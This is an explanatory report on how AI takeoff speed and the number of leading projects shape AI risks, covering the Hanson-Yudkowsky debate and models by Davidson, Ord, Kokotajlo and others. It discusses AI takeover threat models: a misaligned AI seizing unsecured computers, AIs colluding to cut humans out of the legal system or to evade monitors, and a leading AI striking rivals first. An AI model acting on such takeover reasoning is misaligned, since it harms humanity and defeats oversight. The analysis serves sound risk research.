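# How takeoff speed and the number of leading AI projects change which AI risks matter most

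## What takeoff speed, polarity and sources of AI risk mean

*Takeoff* is the transition from AI that can do the work of AI researchers to AI far beyond human ability, and its *speed* is how quickly this happens. *Polarity* is the number of actors or AI systems that hold decisive power. A unipolar world has one, and a multipolar world has several. People argue about speed and polarity partly because both seem to affect which kind of AI disaster deserves the most attention.

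The usual answer runs roughly as follows. If takeoff lasts weeks and one project is well ahead, nearly everything depends on whether that project's AI does what its developers intended, because nobody else will be strong enough to stop it if it does not. If takeoff lasts a decade and dozens of projects keep pace with one another, a single rogue system has many rivals. The worry then moves to terrorists with a bioweapon, states at war, or a public that slowly hands its institutions over to machines. The pairing goes back at least to a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. As a table it looks like this:

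| | One project far ahead | Many projects close together |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** (months or less) | Misalignment: the leading AI pursues aims its developers did not intend | Misalignment, which racing makes worse; war, if a state strikes before its rival pulls away |
| **Slow takeoff** (several years or more) | Seizure of power by the few people who control the leading AI | Misuse, war and gradual loss of human control |

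The usual answer covers only the top-left and bottom-right cells. The other two cells extend the same reasoning, and there is less agreement about what belongs in them.

Tom Davidson, who studied takeoff for the funder Open Philanthropy, gives the reasoning for the top-left cell in his *Takeoff speeds report*. A faster takeoff leaves less time for AI progress to spread around the world, so fewer actors matter and one of them is more likely to gain an overwhelming lead. It also leaves less time to notice warning signs and to practise on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are too weak to do lasting damage. The online essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* gives the reasoning for the bottom-right cell. It supposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task a human can, obeys orders. If takeoff is fairly slow, nobody can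 easily stop others from building their own, so AGI spreads. Its owners then face a prisoner's dilemma that they play only once, in which whoever attacks first probably wins, and the result is disaster even though every AI does as its owner asks.

### Four ways to time a takeoff

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), defined takeoff speed by the time it takes to get from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, he called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. These categories now fit the argument badly because the table above contrasts months with several years, and Bostrom counts both as moderate.

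Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defines takeoff speed by economic growth instead. On his definition, which Davidson quotes, takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output currently takes about two decades to double. Doubling in four years would require growth of roughly 19 percent a year, so even a slow takeoff by this definition would be an upheaval. Davidson also uses the ratio of each doubling time to the next, calling a ratio of four or more fast and a ratio of two or less slow. The industrial revolution falls in between, since the four doublings that ended between 1500 and 1913 each took between a third and a half as long as the one before.

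Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, prefers to measure takeoff speed as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. Each task is weighted by what people earned from it in 2020, and "readily" means that organisations would profit from the switch and could make it within a year if they tried. He guessed that AI able to do all these tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms) as AI able to do 20 percent of them, though he thought anything from ten times to a hundred million times was plausible. He estimated that closing this gap would take about eight years with human effort alone and about five if AI sped up its own development. Running the model over the full range of uncertain inputs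 gave a median of about three years.

But Davidson's best guess for the time from AGI to superintelligence was under a year, mainly because AGI would multiply the research effort going into software more than tenfold. The same forecast therefore implies a takeoff of about three years by Davidson's measure and less than one year by Bostrom's.

The newest measure of takeoff speed is how fast physical technology advances. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years of progress, at the pace of the last two decades, those fields make in each calendar year. On the fast view, they barely speed up for some months while AI improves its own software, and then they make centuries of progress in months, weeks or days. On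 the slow view, AI has to automate its own physical supply chain before the feedback loop starts, so the change takes years and has visible effects along the way. Sceptics expect little or no acceleration. Cotra suspects that different estimates of this number explain much of the remaining disagreement about AI risk, now that even many sceptics expect AGI soon.

The fast view is based on the idea of an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI and so cause AI progress to accelerate rapidly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), gives a simple condition for one, using a model in which A is the quality of AI software and the stock of chips is fixed. Once AI does all the research, research effort grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A raised to the power λ − β. Here λ measures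 how much extra progress comes from extra effort, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. As A improves, its growth rate rises if λ exceeds β and falls if λ is less than β. The paper cites estimates of the ratio of λ to β that are close to 1, the threshold between these outcomes. The ratio is 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15, and the median for other kinds of software is above 1, though not by a statistically significant margin. The model also ignores the computing power that experiments need, which would slow progress, and growth in the supply of chips, which would speed it up.

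The four measures can give different results for the same future. In one hypothetical future, AI can readily automate a fifth of cognitive work in 2030 and all of it, including AI research, at the start of 2034. By September 2034, AI is far more capable than any human. But licensing rules and a shortage of robots slow economic growth, so world output takes from 2034 to 2038 to double, and only later doubles within a single year.

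| Measure | Reading | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: human level to superintelligence | Eight months | Moderate |
| Christiano: doublings of world output | A four-year doubling comes first | Slow |
| Davidson: 20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks | Four years | Slightly slower than his median |
| Cotra: years of technical progress per calendar year | Say one in 2034 and ten in 2038 | Close to her slow view |

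Most of the mismatch comes from Davidson's distinction between the takeoff of AI's capabilities and that of its effects on the world. In his growth model, unlimited cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold if machines, buildings and technology stayed as they were. Effects can also take off faster than capabilities. If regulators kept AI out of the economy almost entirely until a misaligned system took over by force, the effects would arrive all at once after years of steady improvement in the laboratory. Davidson thinks the takeoff of effects probably matters more but is harder to forecast. Which takeoff matters more for ranking risks depends on the risk. Whether one project can overpower the rest depends mostly on capability, while the slow erosion of human influence can go only as fast as institutions adopt AI.

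Some AI safety researchers would rather drop the terms "fast" and "slow" takeoff. They find thresholds like the four-year doubling arbitrary, and see no reason to treat worlds that pass the test separately from worlds that narrowly fail it. They also object that people use the labels to imply other claims without arguing for them. Someone who predicts a slow takeoff often also means that the public will have recognized the danger, or that alignment will have turned out to be easier. These researchers would prefer to name two milestones and say how much time separates them.

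That complaint is largely right, so the rest of this report uses fixed milestones. Takeoff starts when AI can do the work of AI researchers and ends when AI is far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff takes months or less, a slow one takes several years or more, and one that takes a year or two is neither. By this definition, the invented future above has a fast takeoff, whatever happens to its economy. Calling a takeoff fast or slow doesn't imply anything about public alarm or how hard alignment is. A fast takeoff also need not be sudden. Shah and colleagues assume that AI will not leap ahead in ability without a matching rise in computing power and research effort, but they put no limit on how quickly these increases might happen in calendar time.

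### One leader among what?

Polarity also needs a careful definition, because people count different things. Suppose three American companies stay within weeks of each other while every other country trails by two years. There are three leaders if we count companies, but only one if we count states. Or suppose a single company sells its model to forty governments. Power is then spread across forty states, but they all depend on one AI system, so a flaw in its aims would affect all of them at once.

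AI systems are the hardest of the three to count, because a model can run as a million copies. Whether the copies count as one actor or many depends on whether they would act together. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), by a researcher at OpenAI and Harvard, argued that when one copy of a current model is given a task and another is assigned to monitor it, the two do not collude to pursue an agenda of their own. If later models do collude, a world with many companies and many copies could be unipolar in the sense that matters most for misalignment. The number of states usually matters more for war, and the number of companies, or of people inside them, usually matters more for a seizure of power.

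A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to impose one's will on everyone else. Two quantities help determine whether anyone gets one. The *leader's margin* is how far the leading project is ahead, in calendar time or in capability, and the *diffusion lag* is the time between the first project reaching a capability and many others having it. The faster the takeoff, the larger the capability gap that a given lead in time produces. In Cotra's example, a country six months ahead in AI would probably gain a decisive advantage if that lead amounted to centuries of progress in weapons technology. In a ten-year takeoff, six months is only a twentieth of the whole period. Speed alone does not determine polarity, though. Two laboratories could enter a fast takeoff in the same week, and one company that controlled the chip supply could remain the sole leader throughout a slow one.

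### Sorting the sources of risk

Shah and colleagues divide severe harm from AI into four areas. In *misuse*, a user instructs an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. In *misalignment*, the AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. *Mistakes* are harms that the AI system causes unknowingly, as when an AI running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance. *Structural risks* arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not have prevented the harm. The paper acknowledges that the areas overlap and do not cover everything. They are meant to group harms that call for similar countermeasures, mostly ones that an AI developer could take.

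That purpose leaves a gap when it comes to ranking risks. If the heads of an AI company used their own obedient AI to take over a state, this would be neither misuse nor misalignment, because they are the developer and nobody would have acted against the developer's wishes. It would not be a mistake either, and it would hardly count as structural, since one or two people might have prevented it by changing their minds. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses three causes: misuse, misalignment and systemic risk. It counts deliberate harm by corporations and states as misuse but discusses concentration of power under systemic risk, so the same coup could go under either heading. Two people with identical beliefs about the future could therefore publish different rankings just because they classified the coup differently.

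*Small-group seizure of power* has its own entry, apart from misuse by outsiders, because the two risks respond to polarity in opposite ways. Outsiders become more dangerous as powerful AI spreads, while a small group inside the leading project becomes more dangerous if it doesn't. *It's 2030 and we fucked up* also lists misuse and concentration of power separately, because restricting access to AI may help prevent misuse but make concentration of power worse.

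War is also a separate category. A defence ministry that uses AI as its supplier intended is not misusing it in DeepMind's sense. The pressures that lead to war are often structural, but so are those behind *gradual loss of control*, in which humans lose influence step by step as AI systems take over economic, political and cultural roles. Grouping the two together would hide that gradual loss of control needs time, while war can break out in a week, including during a fast takeoff if a state fears that its rival is about to become unbeatable.

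Mistakes play little part in the mapping. Shah and colleagues expect them to cause severe harm much less often than misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, already makes catastrophic human error very rare and should work about as well on AI. Grey and Segerie treat accidents as making other risks worse, which seems more useful here. For example, if a faulty warning system set off a nuclear exchange, the deaths would be counted under war.

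Many cases will still fit more than one heading. *It's 2030 and we fucked up* guesses that if AI turns out badly, the most likely form is a "hot mess" with no single cause, which a ranking by source handles poorly. The threshold for catastrophe also has to be the same for every source. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects around a tenth of the world's population and recovery remains possible, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. Many wars would be catastrophic by this definition but not existential. A source's *level* is its probability of causing a catastrophe that meets the chosen threshold, and its *share* is that level divided by the total from all sources.

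## The 2008 debate that tied takeoff to kinds of danger

In November and December 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about AI takeoff in dozens of posts on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their slang for an AI improving itself explosively. Yudkowsky ended the debate worried about the goals of the first AI to take off. Hanson worried more about how people would compete over the technology and whether they would treat the competition as a war. Much of this difference came from what each man expected takeoff to look like.

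Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which builds tools that help it build better tools. It keeps the improvements to itself until it can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people make better computer tools. Engelbart's team showed off the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that the team fell short of UberTool because good tools need thousands of small insights, which build up across a large community of makers and users. He asked why a small team of AIs should manage what Engelbart's team could not.

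### From self-improvement to one system's goals

Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to rewrite its own code would create a feedback loop, because it would improve the inventor as well as the inventions. Human inventions build on one another, but the brains behind them have hardly changed since before farming. He compared the difference to that between spending the interest on a bond, which gives steady gains, and reinvesting it, which gives exponential ones. Since technology already grows roughly exponentially with nearly unchanged brains, he expected improving brains to produce steeper growth.

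Yudkowsky also tried a toy model in which computer speed y grows as e^t while researchers think at a fixed human pace, so dy/dt = e^t. If the researchers run on the computers they design, their progress depends on y instead of t. He therefore replaced t with y and got dy/dt = e^y. The solution is y = −ln(C − t), which becomes infinite at the finite time C.

He did not treat this as a forecast. Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff* (2008) predicts only that self-improvement will either peter out or explode, because a gentle takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. One reader objected that the equation for compound growth, dy/dt = my, allows any value of m, so it doesn't rule out a moderate pace. That seems right. Yudkowsky's best defence was that the range of speeds people would call moderate is narrow. On a two-gigahertz processor, 10^15 steps in sequence take about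 a week and 10^19 take more than a century, and he saw no reason for takeoff to fall between the two. But another reader pointed out that people would do all the early work of improving the AI and would keep supplying its parts for some time afterwards, which would tie the start of takeoff to human schedules.

Yudkowsky had other reasons besides the feedback loop for expecting a jump. He imagined an AI that runs on a thousand processors and needs fifty years to make its planned changes. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. Ten thousand times the computing power might make it only ten times faster at improving itself, but every later improvement would also run on the added computers. By comparison, our ancestors' brains took about five million years to grow fivefold. He expected a further jump once an AI understood the theory of AI well enough to rewrite the standard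 textbook.

A fast takeoff does not by itself imply that one system would get far ahead of the rest. For that further step, Yudkowsky imagined a country that develops researchers that run as software one day before anyone else, in a world that already has advanced nanotechnology. After an hour they might run at 100,000 times human speed, and after another hour at a million times. The remaining 22 hours of the lead would then be worth about 2,500 years of human thought.

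A lead like that would disappear if other projects could copy the results, so he also argued that they couldn't. AI programs in 2008 had such different designs that they could not use one another's knowledge. Even two copies of the same program, each seeing an apple for the first time, would form concepts that the other could not read. Improvements would therefore stay with the project that made them. He thought that by the time AIs were sophisticated enough to trade improvements, they would be able to do AI research themselves, and takeoff would already have begun.

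The AI's goals matter only at this point in the argument. Yudkowsky imagined an AI with a decisive lead choosing between sharing its technology and trading, for a payoff of 10, and taking over the universe, for a payoff of 1,000. An AI that didn't care about people would take over, but one that did might leave them free despite having the same power. He thought developers would get an AI that cared about people only through very careful design, and much of the modern argument about misalignment is over whether he was right.

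### Many firms and no runaway leader

Hanson also expected enormous growth, but he doubted that a single project could keep it to itself. He counted three jumps in the growth rate so far, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and thought another might come within a century. The transition would take several years and leave the world economy growing a hundred to a thousand times faster, doubling every one to ten weeks.

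His reasons depend on a distinction between a system's *architecture*, its few most important and least modular features, and its *content*, its many small modular parts. He imagined a large community of AI developers who have real customers, follow common standards and share much of their content. If AI improves mainly by accumulating content, the whole sector might grow very quickly, but no one project would get far ahead of the others.

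He also listed conditions that widen or narrow the gap between competitors. The gap grows when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or when winning one round helps a firm win the next. It shrinks when information leaks and when firms share standards or buy inputs from each other. The first form of life seems to have wiped out every rival, whereas the gains from farming and industry spread much more widely, a difference Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that the list was a guide to when people should worry about an AI's values. Yudkowsky added a few items, including how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its ability to compete.

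Hanson relied heavily on law and markets, which still work if nobody pulls far ahead. He compared AI developers to pit bull owners, whose neighbours should allow the dogs only if the owners can pay for any damage. Developers could buy insurance, and insurers worried about large claims would want tests and slower development. Firms afraid of losing the race could swap shares with each other. Hanson thought brain emulations, which are scanned human brains running as software, would probably come before other human-level AI. He expected emulations to leave humans alone mainly because exterminating humans would threaten the institutions that kept the peace among emulations.

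The remaining questions were who would gain and whether some group would use a temporary lead for conquest. Hanson conceded that if the last breakthrough in brain modelling came after computers had become far cheaper than human workers, the group that made it could gain enormous wealth and do as it liked with it. This matters for polarity because one group's power would jump suddenly without any self-improving AI.

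Hanson's view of the timing also affected how urgent he thought AI risk was. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he still thought it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into it, partly because people would know more later. That argument works only if takeoff is slow enough for people to use what they learn.

### Hanson's warning about total war

In "Total Tech Wars", posted on 29 November 2008, Hanson responded to Yudkowsky's example of the one-day lead and to a remark by Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate. Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a technology in private hands. Hanson replied that people can see any conflict as a total war. If they believe the other side will accept only complete victory, they may conclude that they must never cooperate with it and must put everything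 into winning.

He thought the danger was that such a war exists as soon as any substantial group believes it does. Big new technologies make this more likely because they give hope to whoever is behind and frighten whoever is ahead. He therefore asked people not to treat others' talk of total war as strong evidence of what they would do, and not to talk in ways that others could reasonably take as a threat. He later added that most people who thought a plan to build a world-conquering AI could succeed would see the plan as an act of war, no matter how kind its makers said the AI would be.

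Yudkowsky disliked the phrase and said he had never written anything so inflammatory. He thought "winner take all" described the technology, not anyone's hostility. He argued that if progress is smooth, nobody wins everything, even when rivals keep secrets. If it is somewhat steep, one project pulls ahead unless they share, and only in this case can expecting a war bring one about. If there are cliffs, or sudden jumps in progress, someone will eventually be able to take over regardless of what the others do. He put nanotechnology in the middle category and AI in the last. Hanson answered that no human technology had ever given one side such a large advantage, so the claim needed a very good argument.

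The warning still applies despite Yudkowsky's reply, because a state that fears its rival will reach a cliff first has the same motive to strike whether or not the cliff exists. Hanson made nearly this point when he said that projects announcing plans to take over could provoke serious conflict even if no AI could do so. The risk of war therefore depends on what governments believe about takeoff as well as on how takeoff would really go.

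### What evidence could have settled it

Hanson saw the main point of disagreement as locality, or whether growth happens inside one project or across the economy. He thought this depended on how much of AI's power comes from architecture and how quickly people or AIs can find new architectural insights. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million (2^20), but he thought even this was nowhere near enough for one project to take over from a small start. He saw AI research as endless variations on a few recycled designs, in systems that had far too little content.

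Yudkowsky's main evidence that architecture matters was the human brain. It has only about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's and a broadly similar anatomy, yet only humans build civilisations, so a few changes in design seemed able to produce a huge gain. Hanson replied that a fourfold difference in size was far too little to show that returns do not diminish. He also thought that babies inherit a great deal of content, as built-in expectations about which patterns deserve attention, and learn much more from their parents. Yudkowsky himself said the comparison with chimpanzees only "lightly suggests" a threshold. The comparison is weak evidence about machines that people design, and Hanson's impression of the research of his day isn't much stronger.

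Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether AI developers would keep building incompatible systems. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody writing a new AI program could buy ready-made knowledge and plug it in. Hanson thought this had more to do with academics, who get credit for papers but not for compatibility. He said most technologies begin in a confusing variety of styles and then converge on a standard. Hanson liked Cyc, a project to give a computer a huge store of common-sense knowledge, but Yudkowsky said he would not fear Cyc even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon.

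The argument about past transitions was harder to settle because it depended on which events to compare with AI. Hanson compared it with farming and industry, which suggests that growth would speed up greatly and the benefits would spread. Yudkowsky thought only the first replicating molecule and the first human minds were similar enough, and in both cases one lineage took nearly everything. He complained that grouping AI with farming came close to assuming Hanson's conclusion, but his own choice of comparisons has the same problem. Hanson could at least say that economists had spent decades testing their theories of growth. Yudkowsky replied that those theories describe economies full of human-like workers, and that a hundred researchers working for a century can do things that ten thousand working for a year cannot.

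The two men debated in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. According to Hanson's *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, the motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Yudkowsky argued for it. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, with twenty fewer people voting. Hanson gave the shift little weight because he thought contrarians usually gain votes in such debates.

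Hanson himself concluded that one team was very unlikely to find an innovation that took it from being tiny to dominating the world within weeks. A reader replied that this doesn't cover a state that already has a large share of the world's researchers and can keep secrets. Four years separated the first American and Soviet nuclear tests, and a lead that long could be decisive with human-level AI. The objection is good because Hanson's argument is strongest against a small team starting from nothing.

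Brain emulation has since fallen far behind machine learning, which weakens Hanson's version of the argument. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano took over the gradualist side in a 2018 post, though he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

### Speed, locality and values are separate questions

Someone can accept one of Yudkowsky's steps, or one of Hanson's, without accepting the others.

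| | Yudkowsky | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed:** how quickly does AI advance? | Weeks or hours once it can improve itself | A transition of several years, after which the economy doubles in weeks |
| **Locality:** where does the growth happen? | Inside one system, because others cannot copy it in time | Across many firms that trade and copy improvements |
| **Values:** what protects people? | Only AI goals that someone has designed with great care | Law, property and the AIs' need to keep the peace with each other |

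Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to treat the question of speed more rigorously. He borrowed the number k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of neutrons that each neutron in a reactor produces. For AI, k is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. If k is below one, progress dies out. If k is slightly above one, progress resembles today's economy, with growth that compounds and perhaps gradually speeds up. Yudkowsky attributed this middle case to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. If k is well above one and reinvestment is quick, the result is an intelligence explosion.

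The speed depends on how long each round takes as well as on k. In the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes, because the reaction depended on a small fraction of neutrons that were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that can improve itself by rewriting code will advance much faster than one that must wait for a new chip factory each time, even if both get the same return from every round.

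The value of k also doesn't indicate where the growth happens. Yudkowsky asked whether one AI or a global population of AIs could pass the threshold, and discussed local and distributed explosions in a separate section. He warned that his three cases put several possibly independent questions on a single scale. He also said that whether a powerful AI was good or bad would depend only on its goals.

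The wiki entry *AI Takeoff* is less careful. It defines a hard takeoff as a fast, abrupt and local increase in capability, over minutes to months, and then describes it as an AI gaining power without human control. A reader who uses this definition and becomes convinced that AI will advance quickly may think that this is enough to show that a single uncontrolled AI will emerge.

Yudkowsky thought misaligned AI would be dangerous even without locality. If many AIs traded improvements and none got far ahead of the others, he said, they would still leave humans behind, since nobody can upgrade a biological brain with new code. Unless the AIs cared about people, they could easily and profitably agree to cut "statue-slow" humans out of the legal system. Hanson replied that this would be hard to do without damaging the institutions that protected the AIs from each other, and he asked why AIs should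 be purely selfish just because nobody had specially designed them to be friendly.

Hanson's ranking of the dangers depended more on the takeoff forecast than Yudkowsky's did. He agreed that if a single AI could go from stupid to unstoppable in a week, and nobody could prevent others from trying, the only reasonable strategy would be to build a friendly one first. He said he might join Yudkowsky's coalition in that case. Their disagreement about a world of many competing AIs was mostly over whether laws made by humans would keep protecting humans who no longer had much to offer.

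## Estimating the leader's margin and the diffusion lag

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether one project could keep its gains to itself, but in 2008 neither could measure how far ahead a leading project was (the leader's margin) or how long others took to catch up (the diffusion lag). Takeoff speed affects which risks matter most largely through these two quantities. A takeover by one AI, or by the few people who control it, matters more when the margin is large, and misuse by outsiders matters more when the lag is short.

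### From months of lead to years of progress

Suppose two AI projects follow the same path, with the second a time L behind the first. If the leader has made P(t) of progress by time t, the follower has made P(t − L). The gap is P(t) − P(t − L), which equals L multiplied by the leader's average pace over the last stretch of length L. When the pace is steady, this becomes:

capability gap = calendar lead × pace of progress

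We can measure the pace of research in multiples of its pace before AI took over. If research is ten times faster, a three-month lead equals 2.5 years of progress at the old pace. If it is forty times faster, the same lead equals ten years.

The gap takes a while to open. When the leader first jumps to ten times the old pace, the follower is still three months behind. A month later, the leader has made ten months of progress and the follower one, so the gap is a year. It reaches 2.5 years after three months, when the follower makes the same jump, and then stops growing. If the leader later hits a limit, the follower closes the gap over the next three months unless something stops it. If the takeoff takes only two months, the leader finishes a month before the follower starts.

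Davidson made the vague unit "a year of progress" more concrete in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. Better algorithms had been cutting the computing power needed to train a model of given ability by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 2.5. Ten times that pace would be four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000, in a year. He compared this to going from GPT-2 almost to GPT-4, except that the starting point would already match the best human researchers. A three-month lead means an efficiency advantage of about 1.26 times at the old pace and ten times at the faster one.

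Davidson thought a tenfold speed-up was a real possibility. He thought the best objection was that testing new algorithms takes large experiments that run for weeks or months, however many AI researchers there are. On an extreme version of this objection, unlimited AI labour would only double or triple the pace of progress. A three-month lead would then be worth six to nine months of progress, which is much less worrying than the 30 months it would be worth with a tenfold speed-up.

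Davidson also offered a simple test of whether progress would keep speeding up. Suppose one AI researcher takes three months to write three papers, which together make it possible to run two copies on the same chips. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies can write them in two months, so progress accelerates even though ideas have become harder to find. If it takes eight papers, they need four months and progress slows down. At six papers, twice the effort of the first doubling, the pace stays the same. In image recognition, the second doubling of efficiency seemed to take slightly less than twice the effort of the first. Davidson warned that the data were very noisy and might not apply to the algorithms behind more general AI.

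The outcome of this test matters less for estimating a lead than it may seem. Davidson pointed out that progress could be ten times faster for a while even if it later fizzles out. Three months at that pace would be enough for a three-month lead to reach its full size, equal to 2.5 years of progress at the earlier pace.

### What explosive growth would do to a small lead

In Yudkowsky's toy equation, progress becomes infinite on a definite date, as it does in Shah and colleagues' model whenever the growth rate rises as AI improves. Taken literally, that would make every lead decisive, even one of an hour, because the follower's ability would still be finite when the leader's became infinite. Nobody expects exactly this to happen, but it explains why people who think in terms of such curves can see a tiny lead as decisive.

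Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argued that this kind of growth, which he called singular, is harder to get than such equations suggest. AI systems improve in rounds, and each round takes time. He called this the *generation time*. If the nth round takes T_n, growth is singular only when two conditions hold:

- T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … adds up to a finite time, so that infinitely many rounds fit before some date.
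- AI ability grows without limit as the rounds go on.

Ord illustrated the first condition with an old example in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling in speed takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings finish in four years. But if rounds of improvement can never get shorter than some minimum, no singularity occurs, no matter how much each round adds, though growth can still be faster than exponential.

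Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time for each round of improvement. Rewriting the software around a model may take seconds, but training a better model takes months and inventing new chip-making machines takes decades. He sketched a plausible course in which growth speeds up as machines replace people in each round, settles into a much faster exponential once the rounds can't get shorter, and finally levels off.

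The value of a lead therefore depends on how many rounds of improvement it contains. A three-month lead contains one round if a round takes three months, and 13 if a round takes a week. If each of those 13 rounds doubles ability, the leader ends up about 8,000 times ahead; if each adds 10 percent, the leader ends up about 3.5 times ahead. Yudkowsky's imaginary one-day lead would be shorter than one weekly round. The leader's advantage is also temporary, because ability eventually levels off and a rival that nobody has stopped will reach the same plateau a little later.

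None of this makes self-improving AI safe, and Ord didn't say that it did. He expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, which makes a single winner more likely. A tenfold speedup alone would produce a decade of progress each year, with no explosion in the mathematical sense. He also showed that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, we can't tell from measurements over a limited period whether growth is singular. Monthly growth rates of 10, 20 and then 30 percent, for example, would fit a curve that never becomes infinite. He suggested that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, which would show how many rounds of self-improvement fit into a lead of known length.

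### When everyone speeds up

The calculation so far assumes that the follower stays exactly L behind the leader. This assumption is its main weakness, and the best discussion of the problem comes from someone who initially got it wrong.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, disputed the view that a gradual takeoff rules out a single winner. He imagined a takeoff like the industrial revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. He argued that a thirty-year lead in technology was probably enough to dominate everyone else during and after the industrial revolution, so he estimated that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough in a slow AI takeoff. Leads of that size are fairly common in technology today. He thought no country took over the world in the nineteenth century because rivals had decades to copy ideas from an entire economy, whereas a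 company can hoard its AI research for a few years.

He later decided that the argument had a serious flaw. As he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he had mixed up a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If everyone gains 100 ideas a year and the leader is hoarding 300 that nobody else has, the leader is three years ahead. But if public discoveries then let everyone gain 1,000 a year, a rival can find those 300 in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need to hoard 3,000.

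Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the time gap stays at three seconds. This represents the case where each project relies on its own discoveries. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The front car gains a little distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks sharply.

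The same objection applies to society as a whole. If factories, armies, spies and parliaments all ran a hundred times faster, a one-year lead would be as powerful as a century's lead is now, but just as hard to get, so the speedup wouldn't change who wins.

AI research will probably speed up more than everything else, though. A reader suggested to Kokotajlo that leaks and spying would lag behind the technology because they depend on people and institutions. He agreed that this would help the leader but wasn't sure it would be enough to offset the automatic shrinking of leads. A simple way to combine the two effects is to multiply the old lag by the speed-up in research and divide it by the speed-up in copying, which gives the leader's margin in months of progress at the old pace. Suppose rivals used to need six months to copy an advance. If research becomes ten times faster and copying twice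 as fast, they will need three months, and the leader will be ahead by 2.5 years of progress at the old pace. If both become ten times faster, the margin will still be six months of such progress.

Kokotajlo came to think that a single winner is less likely the more widely projects share in the progress. But one project can still make a disproportionate share of the progress in a slow takeoff. He guessed that if one company was doing 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, it would probably gain a decisive advantage, though he gave no calculation for the 30 percent. He also conceded that his model did not settle whether dominance depends on a lead in ideas or a lead in time. The distinction matters a great deal because, in his corrected version, one lead can grow while the other shrinks.

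### Attack, defence and a rival that starts late

A capability gap matters for polarity only if the leader can use it to disable its rivals before they can protect themselves. *The Polarity Problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, models this race with two AIs that both seek power. It defines "takeoff" as the time, written here as T, from an AI's creation until it is free to act and able to plan an attack or a defence. The second AI starts after the first by a lag L. An attack takes a time A to prepare and carry out, and a defence takes D.

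The first AI can strike at time T + A. The second is safe from time L + T + D. The first AI therefore wins if T + A < L + T + D, which simplifies to:

A < L + D

With a lag of three months and a defence that takes one month, the first AI wins if its attack takes less than four months. Takeoff time cancels out of this condition, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concluded that it has no effect on polarity.

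That is correct within the model, but speed can still matter by changing the other three quantities. Suppose an attack takes ten months, a defence takes five, and the lag is three. The attack is too slow, because the lag and the defence together take only eight months. If both AIs work ten times faster but the rival still starts three months late, the attack takes one month, the lag and defence take 3.5, and the first AI wins. If the lag also shrinks to a tenth, the lag and defence take only 0.8 months, and the attack is too slow again. The economy-wide objection therefore applies here too, and the answer depends on whether the lag shrinks along with everything else.

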